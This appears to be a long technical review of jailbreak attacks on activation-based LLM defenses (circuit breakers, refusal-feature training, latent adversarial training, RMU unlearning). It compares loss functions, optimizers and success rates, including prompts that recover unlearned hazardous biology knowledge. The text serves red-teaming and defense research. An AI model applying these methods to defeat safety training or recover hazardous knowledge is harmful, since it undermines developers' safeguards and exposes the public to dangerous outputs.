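*Breaking Circuit Breakers* describes two attacks by Confirm Labs, the group behind *FLRT*, on the defended Llama-3. The first kept token forcing and changed only the target. Confirm Labs tried four openings on a single request. One began with "Sure", one began with "Here", and one began as a refusal and then took it back. The fourth, which went straight to the first item of a numbered list, worked. The post calls this a moderate vulnerability.

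The second attack used the student-teacher loss from *FLRT*, which rewards a prompt for making the model's activations match those of a copy that complies. According to the post, this broke the model easily, even when the prompt also had to read as fluent text. Of the attacks discussed here, only this one minimized an activation loss on a model whose activations had been rerouted. It is therefore the most direct evidence for activation losses, but also the thinnest, because the post includes neither a success rate nor the number of requests the group tried.

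It is also unclear how much the activation loss contributed. The search in *FLRT* is more flexible than plain GCG, and its full loss includes some token forcing. In the first attack, a better target was enough for at least one request. Running the same search with token forcing alone, using a target written by the compliant copy, would isolate the effect of the activations.

In *FLRT*, the copy is the victim model retrained on harmful examples. If Confirm Labs did the same here, the copy was a rerouted model that had learned to comply again, and its activations may differ from those of the original Llama-3. The attack would then show that a prompt can bring the defended model close to the retrained one, but not that a prompt can undo the rerouting.

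The post also overstates its criticism of the original evaluation by claiming that all the attacks relied on token forcing, when PAIR, TAP-T and prefilling did not.

Readers of the post disagreed about how much such a small test can show. One objected that the author had chosen the target and evaluated it on the same request. The attack also needs a person or a second model to write a plausible opening, and the reader thought developers could easily train against such openings. The author replied that finding one had taken only four tries, that there are many possible openings, and that they had not seen a model come close to resisting all of them.

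Another reader argued that a defense has to hold in the worst case, so a single failure is informative. A reader replied that a defense can also be valuable if it makes attacks take more effort, and that it would be a very strong result if circuit breakers forced an attacker to run GCG four times as many times for each success. The same reader warned that apparent jailbreaks often fail on requests that need detailed knowledge.

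Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breakers lower the success rate of attacks, and testing that takes many requests. A single success refutes only the claim that nobody can break a defense. One comment pointed to a report that someone had jailbroken Cygnet, a version of Llama from the company behind circuit breakers, in three hours. Cygnet probably has other safety training, so this is better evidence of the attacker's skill than of how well any particular training loss works.

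### Prompts made on the undefended model

Huang and colleagues tested far more requests, but they made all their prompts on the undefended Llama-3 and then sent them to the defended models. The IRIS loss, which penalizes activations along the refusal direction, therefore never used a rerouted activation. Their results show that prompts that suppress refusal in the original model can also work on the defended one, but not what happens when an attacker minimizes an activation loss on the defended model itself.

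The table gives their success rates on AdvBench, as judged by Llama Guard 2. "Own prompt" is the rate when each of 50 requests is tested with the prompt made for it. "Best prompt" is the rate when one of those 50 prompts is used on 50 new requests.

| Attack | Llama-3, own prompt | Llama-3, best prompt | Mistral, own prompt | Mistral, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 18% | – | 12% | – |
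| IRIS with GCG | – | 74% | – | 90% |
| AutoDAN | 16% | 34% | 28% | 70% |
| IRIS with AutoDAN | 28% | 46% | 18% | 56% |
| SCAV | 8% | 10% | 16% | 66% |

The last three rows use the same search and the same kind of handwritten starting prompt, so they come closest to isolating the effect of the loss. With the best prompt, IRIS did better than plain AutoDAN on Llama-3 and worse on Mistral. SCAV, which aims for the harmless side of a classifier trained on activations, did worse than AutoDAN on both models, with 10% against AutoDAN's 34% on Llama-3. An activation loss can therefore make transfer to a defended model worse. Each figure comes from one prompt and 50 requests, so the smaller differences mean little.

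The highest rates come from IRIS with GCG, which doesn't start from handwritten text. The paper doesn't report a rate for the best plain GCG suffix, which would be the natural comparison. The 18% and 12% for GCG are for suffixes used on their own requests, and choosing the best prompt can make a large difference. It raised plain AutoDAN's rate on Mistral from 28% to 70% with no change in the loss. The paper also defines the best prompt separately for each pair of source and target models, so an attacker would first need 2,500 replies from the defended model to find it.

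The GCG figures are also odd. The suffixes worked on 2% of their own requests against the undefended Llama-3, but on 18% against the version with circuit breakers. AutoDAN's rate similarly rose from 2% to 16%. Llama Guard 2 labeling some of the defended model's garbled replies as unsafe is a likelier explanation than the defense making the model easier to jailbreak. Huang and colleagues think this judge undercounts successes, but it may overcount them against circuit breakers. In that case, the 74% is probably too high as well. A run on the same requests with no suffix would have shown how often the judge flags the defended model's ordinary output.

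The same doubt applies to a result in the paper's appendix. Huang and colleagues computed the refusal direction on the undefended Llama-3 and removed it from the defended model's activations. The attack succeeded on 94% of 50 requests, about the same rate as on the model without circuit breakers. If the result is right, rerouting gave no protection against this edit, and preventing refusal would be enough to defeat the defense after all.

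Two earlier results suggest that circuit breakers can resist such attacks. Pushing the defended Llama-3's activations away from refusal rarely worked, and removing the refusal direction from a defended Chameleon reduced refusals but seldom produced harmful answers. Differences in the edits and requests may explain part of the disagreement, but the two earlier experiments also had better safeguards against judging errors. Scoring the replies from Huang and colleagues' experiment with the HarmBench classifier would do much to resolve the disagreement.

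They did use that classifier for their best-known result. The best prompt from IRIS with AutoDAN succeeded on 25% of HarmBench requests against the defended Llama-3, and at least one of the 50 prompts succeeded on 65% of requests. The abstract compares the 25% with 2.5% for white-box GCG, which comes from the original evaluation.

The IRIS prompt used a different loss and search, but it also had a handwritten start, and the researchers picked it as the best of 50. There is no HarmBench figure for plain AutoDAN prompts made in the same way. On AdvBench, plain AutoDAN achieved most of the attack's success without the IRIS loss, so the handwritten start, the selection and the move to the undefended model could explain most of the tenfold gap on HarmBench.

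### The same loss with a better search

Schwinn and Geisler kept token forcing and still broke the defense, but they attacked the input vectors instead of searching for text. They changed the original embedding-space attack in two ways. They found it very sensitive to step size, so they switched from ordinary gradient descent to signed gradient descent. The ordinary method moves each coordinate in proportion to its gradient, while the signed method uses only the gradient's sign and moves every coordinate by the same amount. They also replaced the meaningless starting text with a short instruction asking the model to comply.

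Together these changes account for the rise to 51.7% on Llama-3 and a similar rise on Mistral, from 15.7% to 57.2%. Schwinn and Geisler did no further tuning. They didn't test the two changes separately or measure how often the starting instruction worked with no optimization, so it's unknown how much of the rise came from the search and how much from the starting point. The loss function stayed the same, so a weak search can be part of the reason token forcing fails against circuit breakers, at least when the attacker can use vectors that match no real token.

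The last step, from about half to 100% on both models, came from counting the best of 20 replies, which they generated at five-step intervals during each attack. More tries can have a large effect even with a weak attack. If each of 20 replies had an independent 9.6% chance of success, the rate of the original attack, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-(1-0.096)^{20}\approx 0.87.$$

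The figure would be lower for the real replies, because they come from successive steps of one attack and so aren't independent, and because some requests are harder than others. Even so, the 100% isn't comparable to rates that allow only one reply per request.

Counting the best of 20 replies also gives the HarmBench classifier 20 chances to make a mistake. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 replies it had labeled harmful and found one error, on a request where other replies were in fact harmful. Of 20 replies it had labeled harmless, three were harmful. Its errors therefore probably didn't inflate the result much.

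The improved attack also reached 100% on the undefended Llama-2, Vicuna and an earlier Mistral. Because it breaks both defended and undefended models, it can't measure how much protection circuit breakers add. Schwinn and Geisler recommend it mainly as a sanity check, and consider the threat realistic only for models with public weights.

### Scoring the whole reply

The clearest evidence that changing the loss helps comes from an attack that doesn't use activations. The judge-based loss of Geisler and colleagues covers several complete replies $y_1,\dots,y_K$. The HarmBench classifier gives each one a harmfulness score $R(y_i)$ between 0 and 1. Leaving out some weighting of individual tokens, the loss is

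$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[R(y_i)-\frac{1}{K}\Big(0.1+\sum_{j\neq i}R(y_j)\Big)\Big]\log p(y_i\mid x).$$

The bracket compares each reply's score with roughly the average of the others. The search tries to make the reply more likely if the bracket is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The attacker supplies one of the replies, the seed, which always counts as at least 0.5 so that the search has a target. The model writes two more, its most probable reply and a random one. Once the search has produced a harmful reply, the loss includes that too. The table gives the weights in brackets for a search in which both of the model's current replies are refusals.

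| Reply | Score | Weight before any success | Weight after one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Most probable reply | 0 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Random reply | 0 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Harmful reply found earlier | 1 | – | 0.85 |

Before the first success, the loss is close to token forcing on the seed, with a penalty on the model's current output. Afterward, it mostly favors a harmful answer that the model itself generated. Early successes are rare against circuit breakers, so the choice of seed probably matters a good deal.

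Geisler and colleagues tested this by also using openings from AdvPrefix, Zhu and colleagues' method for finding better targets for each request. They made these openings for the undefended Llama-3. The opening served as the target for token forcing and as the seed for the new loss.

| Loss and opening | Llama-3 | Llama-3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Token forcing, stock opening | 35% | 2% |
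| Token forcing, AdvPrefix opening | 70% | 14% |
| Judge-based loss, stock opening | 73% | 23% |
| Judge-based loss, AdvPrefix opening | 81% | 48% |

The published tests of IRIS lack this four-way comparison. On the undefended model, either the better opening or the new loss alone roughly doubles the success rate, and using both adds only a little more, so their benefits largely overlap. On the defended model, the better opening alone adds 12 percentage points and the new loss alone adds 21, but together they add 46, more than the sum of their separate gains.

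The two changes may solve different problems, which would explain the pattern. A good opening makes a first harmful reply easier to reach. The new loss can then build on that reply, whereas token forcing keeps optimizing for the opening.

The paper's headline success rate of 50% is for attacks seeded from successful attacks on the undefended model. It covers only the requests on which those earlier attacks worked, which are probably the easier ones. If the earlier attacks worked on 73% of requests and the seeded attacks failed on all the rest, the success rate over the whole set would be about 37%. The 48% in the table is not limited to those easier requests, so it is the better number to quote.

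Each step with the new loss also takes longer than in plain GCG, about twice as long when the replies are short and harmless and up to eleven times as long when they are long and harmful. Geisler and colleagues ran both losses for the same number of steps, so the new loss got more computing time. On the undefended Llama-3, the new loss did better than GCG for most amounts of computing time, even when GCG ran for ten times as many steps. They didn't repeat that comparison with circuit breakers, so it is unclear how much token forcing would gain from longer runs there.

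A more serious concern is that the HarmBench classifier both guides the search and determines whether it has succeeded. The search could end up fooling the classifier instead of getting useful answers. The classifier processes at most 128 tokens of a reply during the search and 512 in the final test. This difference offers some protection, but not against a classifier error that persists at both lengths.

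In another experiment, Geisler and colleagues combined their loss with a different optimizer and used a smaller HarmBench judge to guide it. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the success rate was 96% according to that judge and 70% according to the main classifier, for replies of the same length. With token forcing, the rates were 66% and 58%. The wider gap with their loss suggests that the search had partly adapted to the judge guiding it. With longer replies, the main classifier's figure rose to 82%, still well above the 56% for token forcing, so a good part of the gain on that model was real. There is no matching check on the defended Llama-3, whose replies often begin to stutter, so the 48% may be somewhat inflated.

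### An attacker that learns

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) replaced the token search with a language model that writes whole prompts. They tested twelve defenses, including circuit breakers, and reported a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench.

The attacking model has no safety training and receives the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense. Each session has five rounds, in which the attacker writes a prompt, receives the defended model's reply and a score, and reasons about both before trying again. It runs 32 sessions for each request, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates its weights to favor what scored well, so the attack improves across sessions as well as within them.

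The score is the sum of the perplexity of a fixed target, which rises and falls with the token-forcing loss, and the HarmBench classifier's rating of the reply. Neither part uses hidden activations, and the attacker needs only the defended model's outputs and token probabilities. Like Geisler and colleagues' attack, this one combines a target with a judgment of the full reply. Nasr and colleagues don't report a run with only one part of the score, so it is unclear which mattered more.

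The attacker tries 160 prompts per request, over five rounds in each of 32 sessions, and the success rate seems to count a request as broken if any prompt worked. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting the score, because against another defense the attacker had learned to repeat a string many times so that the model would echo it.

The paper doesn't name the model with circuit breakers or report how the same attack performs without them, so the 100% success rate can't show whether circuit breakers made the attack slower or made it require more computation. Against RPO, a defense that adds protective text to the prompt, the attack had a 98% success rate, and the researchers saw no measurable difference from having no defense.

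Nasr and colleagues deliberately leave that question aside. They ask whether an attacker with plenty of resources can break a defense at all, and argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure if a day of computing on a cluster can break it. Readers of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* disagreed over the same point. A developer deciding whether to add circuit breakers to a product that also limits how often users can try would still want to know how much effort an attack takes.

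Their explanation for the failure is less convincing than the result. They group circuit breakers with defenses that train on known attacks and conclude that such training doesn't generalize to new ones. But Zou and colleagues used no attack prompts in training. The defense may have failed because its training examples covered too little harmful text, or because some prompts lead to harmful answers through activations that the training didn't change. The experiment doesn't show which.

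### Many tries without a search on the defended model

More tries don't help much if the prompts are poor. With 200 suffixes per request, the generator from *AmpleGCG-Plus* succeeded on 95 of 100 test requests against the undefended Llama-2, counting only replies that two classifiers both labeled harmful. After the researchers applied circuit breakers to Llama-2 using the published training code, the generator succeeded on none of the 100.

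Extending the test to all 520 AdvBench requests, many of which the generator had seen in training, later produced 10 successes. Across those 10 requests, 65 suffixes worked, out of roughly 100,000 tried. The generator's training data already contained 22 of the 65.

These suffixes came from token forcing on the undefended model, like the plain GCG suffixes that Huang and colleagues transferred to the defended Llama-3. *AmpleGCG-Plus* reported a success rate of 2% with 200 tries per request, while Huang and colleagues reported 18% with a single try. Llama-2 is often harder to jailbreak than other models, which could explain some of the gap. But *AmpleGCG-Plus* also judged replies more strictly, so the gap adds to the suspicion that Llama Guard 2 flagged replies that weren't real answers.

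### The results side by side

The table lists the main results, all for Llama-3-8B except the last two. The trained attacker was tested on a model the paper doesn't name, and the suffix generator was tested on Llama-2-7B. "Text only" means the attacker made the prompts on an undefended model and had no access to the defended model's internals.

| Attack | What the loss or score uses | Access to the defended model | Test set | Judge | Success rate |
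|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, original evaluation | Fixed opening | Weights | HarmBench | HarmBench classifier, checked by hand | 2.5% |
| Activation matching | Activations of a compliant copy | Weights | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| IRIS with GCG, best suffix | Refusal direction and a target reply | Text only | 50 AdvBench requests | Llama Guard 2 | 74% |
| SCAV, best prompt | Classifier on activations | Text only | 50 AdvBench requests | Llama Guard 2 | 10% |
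| AutoDAN, best prompt | Fixed opening | Text only | 50 AdvBench requests | Llama Guard 2 | 34% |
| IRIS with AutoDAN, best prompt | Refusal direction and a target reply | Text only | HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 25% |
| IRIS with AutoDAN, any of 50 prompts | Refusal direction and a target reply | Text only | HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 65% |
| Embedding-space attack, improved | Fixed opening | Weights and input vectors | HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 51.7% |
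| Embedding-space attack, any of 20 replies | Fixed opening | Weights and input vectors | HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 100% |
| GCG with judge-based loss, stock seed | Harmfulness of whole replies | Weights | HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 23% |
| GCG with judge-based loss, AdvPrefix seed | Harmfulness of whole replies | Weights | HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 48% |
| Trained attacker, 160 prompts | Fixed target and harmfulness of the reply | Outputs and token probabilities | HarmBench | HarmBench classifier, checked by hand | 100% |
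| Suffix generator, any of 200 suffixes | Fixed opening | Text only | 520 AdvBench requests | Two classifiers that must agree | 2% |

The success rates in the last column were measured differently, so they don't show that activation losses do better than losses on the output. The 74% for IRIS is for one prompt chosen from 50, tested on AdvBench requests with a judge that may have counted garbled text as a success. The 23% for the judge-based loss is for one suffix per request, tested on HarmBench with a stricter classifier. When Huang and colleagues switched to HarmBench and the stricter classifier, their best prompt scored 25%, but they had also changed the search to AutoDAN.

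The two rates of 100% aren't equivalent either. One attacker used input vectors that nobody can type, and the other wrote prompts that would work in a chat window. The second attack is much more worrying for a company that keeps its weights private, if the attacker can get token probabilities and enough tries.

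## Adversarial training and unlearning that work on activations

Circuit breaker training uses harmful text but no attacks. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it to respond safely. R2D2, a method from the HarmBench paper, uses GCG suffixes as the attacks, which requires thousands of model runs for every one in ordinary training. Xu and colleagues name heavy computation as a common weakness of jailbreak defenses. Attacking the activations directly takes much less computation because it needs no search over tokens, and two methods from 2024 use such attacks in training.

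### Refusing without the refusal direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, use directional ablation as the attack. Their method, ReFAT, trains a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is missing from its activations, so the model has to learn other ways to recognize them. If $H$ stands for the activations on a request $x$, and $H-R$ for the same activations without the refusal component at any layer, the loss is

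$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\,p\log P(y\mid x, H-R) + (1-p)\log P(y\mid x,H)\,\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log P(y\mid x,H)\big].$$

The reply $y$ is a refusal for harmful requests and a helpful answer for harmless ones, and $p$ is the probability of removing the direction. The direction changes as the weights change, so the program recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The finished model runs with nothing removed.

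Yu and colleagues argue that jailbreaks in general work by suppressing the refusal direction. They took successful prompts from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and handwritten templates, and reset the activations' component along that direction to its average on harmful requests without a jailbreak. This stopped almost all the attacks. But adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so a high enough component might cause a refusal whatever the attack had changed. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can override these attacks, but not that they all depend on suppressing it.

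They also argue that ablation comes close to the worst possible change to the activations. To test this, they compared refusal directions with 99 random directions of the same length, and the refusal directions from the last few layers were among the most damaging. This is a weak test, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions usually does very little. A direction found by gradient descent would have been a fairer comparison.

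When Yu and colleagues attack a finished model, they set the refusal component to its average on harmless requests, because setting it to zero noticeably damaged the model in small early experiments. The squared refusal loss also pushes the component toward zero, which may be the wrong target. During training, however, this correction made little difference, and they left it out to save time.

The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B on 400 requests, averaged over three judges. "Embedding-space training" perturbs the input vectors. The next part covers latent adversarial training.

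| Training method | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | – |
| Ordinary refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 2,566 / 6 |
| Embedding-space training | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 11 / 11 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 1.5 / 1 |

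Only ReFAT withstands removal of the refusal direction, which is expected because it is trained against that attack. It also helps against PAIR and GCG, which is better evidence because its training includes neither. Two other methods resisted GCG slightly better on this model, but on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, ReFAT had the lowest rates for both attacks of the methods tested. Side effects were small. Llama-3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 65.9 to 65.2, and the model still answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless requests.

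ReFAT needs 2.5 passes, compared with 2 for ordinary fine-tuning and 2,572 for R2D2. R2D2 therefore needs about 1,000 times as many passes as ReFAT. The paper's figure of 1,700 times is right only for forward passes.

The trained Llama-3 often began in a friendly tone and then refused, even with the refusal direction removed. The GCG prompts that succeeded often made the model switch to another language or slang. Yu and colleagues suspect that the refusal direction they trained against, which comes from ordinary English requests, doesn't cover such text.

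### Training against an optimized perturbation

ReFAT always makes the same kind of change. In latent adversarial training (LAT), the program searches for a new harmful change to the activations at every step. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted version, which needs a refusal $y$ and a harmful reply $\tilde y$ for each request. If $h$ is the activations on the request, training minimizes

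$$-\log P_\theta(y \mid h+\delta^\star), \qquad \delta^\star = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\, \log P_\theta(\tilde y \mid h+\delta).$$

The inner search finds the perturbation $\delta^\star$, with norm at most $\epsilon$, that makes the harmful reply most likely. The outer step then changes the weights $\theta$ so that the model refuses despite the perturbation. In the jailbreak experiments, the inner search perturbed four layers, each with its own limit, and only at the prompt tokens.

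This inner attack perturbs activations directly to change the output words, whereas a prompt attack with an activation loss searches for a prompt that produces certain activations. LAT should therefore protect against such a prompt if a small perturbation could move the activations in the same way. In earlier versions of LAT, the inner attack had no harmful target and only made the desired reply less likely. In a comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues, this untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others.

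| Attack on Llama-3-8B | No further training | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The last column combines LAT with perturbations of the input vectors, so it doesn't show the separate effect of perturbing the hidden layers. Plain refusal training also accounts for most of the gain against GCG here, although it had no effect in Yu and colleagues' test. The results probably differ because Sheshadri and colleagues train the model away from harmful replies as well as toward refusals.

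They estimate that in some cases more than half of the successes their judge counted were false, so the true success rates are probably lower. But they could still jailbreak the trained Llama-3 by hand with prompts in ordinary prose. The full method lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.8 to 61.3.

On Llama-2, LAT took nine times as many passes as refusal training, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. R2D2 therefore took more than 700 times as many passes as LAT, but about 36 times as many GPU hours.

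Yu and colleagues report a later test of LAT on the Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. Removing the refusal direction still worked on 45.0% of requests. One possible reason is that LAT limits the size of the perturbations used in training to $\epsilon$. Suppose an activation is $(3,4)$, the refusal direction is $(1,0)$ and $\epsilon$ is 2. Ablation moves the activation to $(0,4)$, a distance of 3, which is more than the 2 allowed in training. Ablation also acts at every layer, while the training perturbed only four.

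This was an edit, though, and neither paper searches for prompts with an activation loss. The refusal loss from IRIS would probably be a poor choice against ReFAT, which trains the model to refuse even when the projection is low. An attacker could instead penalize another direction that affects refusal, since Wollschläger and colleagues found several in a single model and ReFAT removes only one at each layer. A loss that allows large changes at many layers might work better against LAT, if any prompt can produce such changes.

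### Scrambling activations on hazardous topics

Unlearning has a different aim, which is to remove dangerous knowledge so that a jailbroken model has nothing useful to reveal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), along with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. RMU trains on a "forget" set of text about the hazardous subject and a "retain" set of other text. For the activation $h$ of each token at a chosen layer, the loss is

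$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h - h_{\text{original}}\rVert^2,$$

where $u$ is a random unit vector, fixed before training, $c$ sets its length and $\alpha$ weights the second term. Representation rerouting leaves open where harmful activations end up, but RMU sends them all to the same meaningless vector. In Zephyr-7B, the model most of these studies use, RMU changes only layers 5 to 7.

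Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that the scrambling works much like a switch. In one question, the activations looked normal until the first technical term, and from then on nearly all of them pointed in the same direction. Harmless questions can also trigger the scrambling. When they asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the model began with sensible advice about washing hands and then broke down into fragments.

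Later work tries to make the scrambling more precise. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs activations regardless of which features carry the hazardous knowledge, and proposes a selective version. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) found that RMU fails at later layers, where activations are already longer than $c$. Scaling the target to the length of each activation fixed this. At layer 7, it also lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 28.8% to 23.7%, which is close to chance, but lowered the MMLU score by 1.8 points.

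Sheshadri and colleagues combined RMU with LAT and then briefly retrained the model on two hazardous examples. Accuracy on the biology questions rose to 43.0%, compared with 50.3% for RMU alone. With only three runs of each and standard errors of about six and seven points, this difference could be due to chance.

### Why plain GCG fails against RMU

In early tests, GCG could not recover the lost knowledge. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the gradient. If RMU works perfectly, the activation on a hazardous prompt is $cu+\varepsilon$ with a tiny error $\varepsilon$, whatever the rest of the prompt contains. Changing a token then hardly changes the activation, so the gradient of the loss is close to zero.

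GCG uses only the ranking of the gradient's entries, so a small gradient would not stop it, and the argument holds only if the ranking is also uninformative. Dang and colleagues didn't measure whether it is. Their reasoning would also apply to an activation loss at the scrambled layer, since the activation itself would barely move. But it applies only once the scrambling has begun, and a prompt might prevent that.

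Łucki and colleagues give a simpler reason. When they prefilled the model's reply with the start of a correct answer, the model still wrote nonsense, no matter how much of the answer they supplied. So token forcing has the same weakness here as it does against circuit breakers.

### Prompt search with the original model as the target

Their adapted attack did use activations. It builds on the loss from *FLRT*, with the model before unlearning in the role of the compliant copy. For adversarial text $x$, a question $q$ and a reply $t$ written by the original model, the main new term is the average over positions and layers of

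$$\big\lVert h^{(\ell)}_{\text{unlearned}}(x,q,t) - h^{(\ell)}_{\text{original}}(x,q,t)\big\rVert^2.$$

The attack on RMU used the layers that the defense had changed and included the question's own tokens. It put the adversarial text before the question, because a suffix can't affect the tokens that set off the scrambling. It also kept a token-forcing term.

*FLRT* uses a fixed target, but Łucki and colleagues gave the adversarial text to both models. The loss then measures whether the two models process it the same way, as they should when the scrambling stays off. Łucki and colleagues report that this worked much better than a fixed target, but give no figures.

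The researchers optimized the text on six questions and tested it on all 1,273 biology questions. For comparison, they attacked two other versions of Zephyr, one trained with NPO, which makes hazardous answers less likely, and one trained with DPO, which trains the model to prefer refusals.

| Accuracy on the biology questions | No attack | Optimized prefix | Activations edited |
|---|---|---|---|
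| Original model | 64.4% | – | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 45.1% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 49.0% | 50.7% |

The prefix recovered about 70% of the accuracy that RMU had removed. On the cybersecurity questions, where RMU had removed less, the prefix recovered about half. Removing a separate direction at each layer recovered all of the lost accuracy, so the knowledge was still in the weights.

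The activation term's contribution is unknown because the paper has no run without it, and the attack also changed the position and length of the adversarial text, the search procedure and the starting point. The attack gained 16 to 21 points even on NPO and DPO, which do not train on activations, so undoing a scrambled layer cannot explain all of its strength.

Another experiment in the same paper better isolates the value of activations. Small changes to the questions' wording at regular intervals hardly affected the RMU model's accuracy. When a program instead chose where to make the changes by checking which tokens' activations pointed along the direction linked to unlearning, the model's accuracy came within 2.2 points of the original model's on the same altered questions. The attack used no target reply or gradient, so only the activations guided it. This is good evidence that reading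 activations can help an attacker defeat RMU, whose scrambling depends heavily on individual words.

A model is accurate here if it gives the right option the highest probability among four, which it can do without being able to write a usable answer. Łucki and colleagues compared 24 prefixes and found it easy to make the RMU model write confidently about a question, but its answers were often wrong. Some of the prefixes that produced the highest accuracy left its text garbled.

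### A safeguard that acts when a detector fires

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, from September 2026, also tests a defense that doesn't change the model's weights. A linear probe reads the activations once, before the reply begins. If it classifies the prompt as harmful, the program adds the refusal direction to the activations throughout the reply.

The most favorable test used Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information from token to token in a running state instead of using attention. The researchers optimized GCG suffixes with the safeguard in place. The probe fired on all 100 attacked prompts, and the attack succeeded on 1.0% of them, compared with 15.0% without the safeguard. The attack was weak even without the safeguard, and the difference is 14 prompts on one model. A passage in the appendix contradicts the main text by stating that the researchers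 did not run GCG on this model.

On Mistral-7B, a transformer, suffixes optimized against the safeguard with a token-forcing loss succeeded 15.3% of the time, compared with 3.7% for ordinary GCG suffixes, according to a judge that reads the whole reply.

The main tests also used replies of only 64 tokens. At 256 tokens, a handwritten jailbreak succeeded on 17.5% of requests to the protected Falcon-Mamba, up from 5.0%, and only about a tenth of the replies were coherent. No protection strength the researchers tried both stopped the jailbreak and kept the text readable.

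Adding the refusal direction also gave no better protection than returning a fixed refusal whenever the probe fired. Both methods refused nearly half of a set of difficult but harmless requests. The protection therefore depends on the probe. Adaptive attacks have defeated several published detectors that read activations, including one version of this probe.
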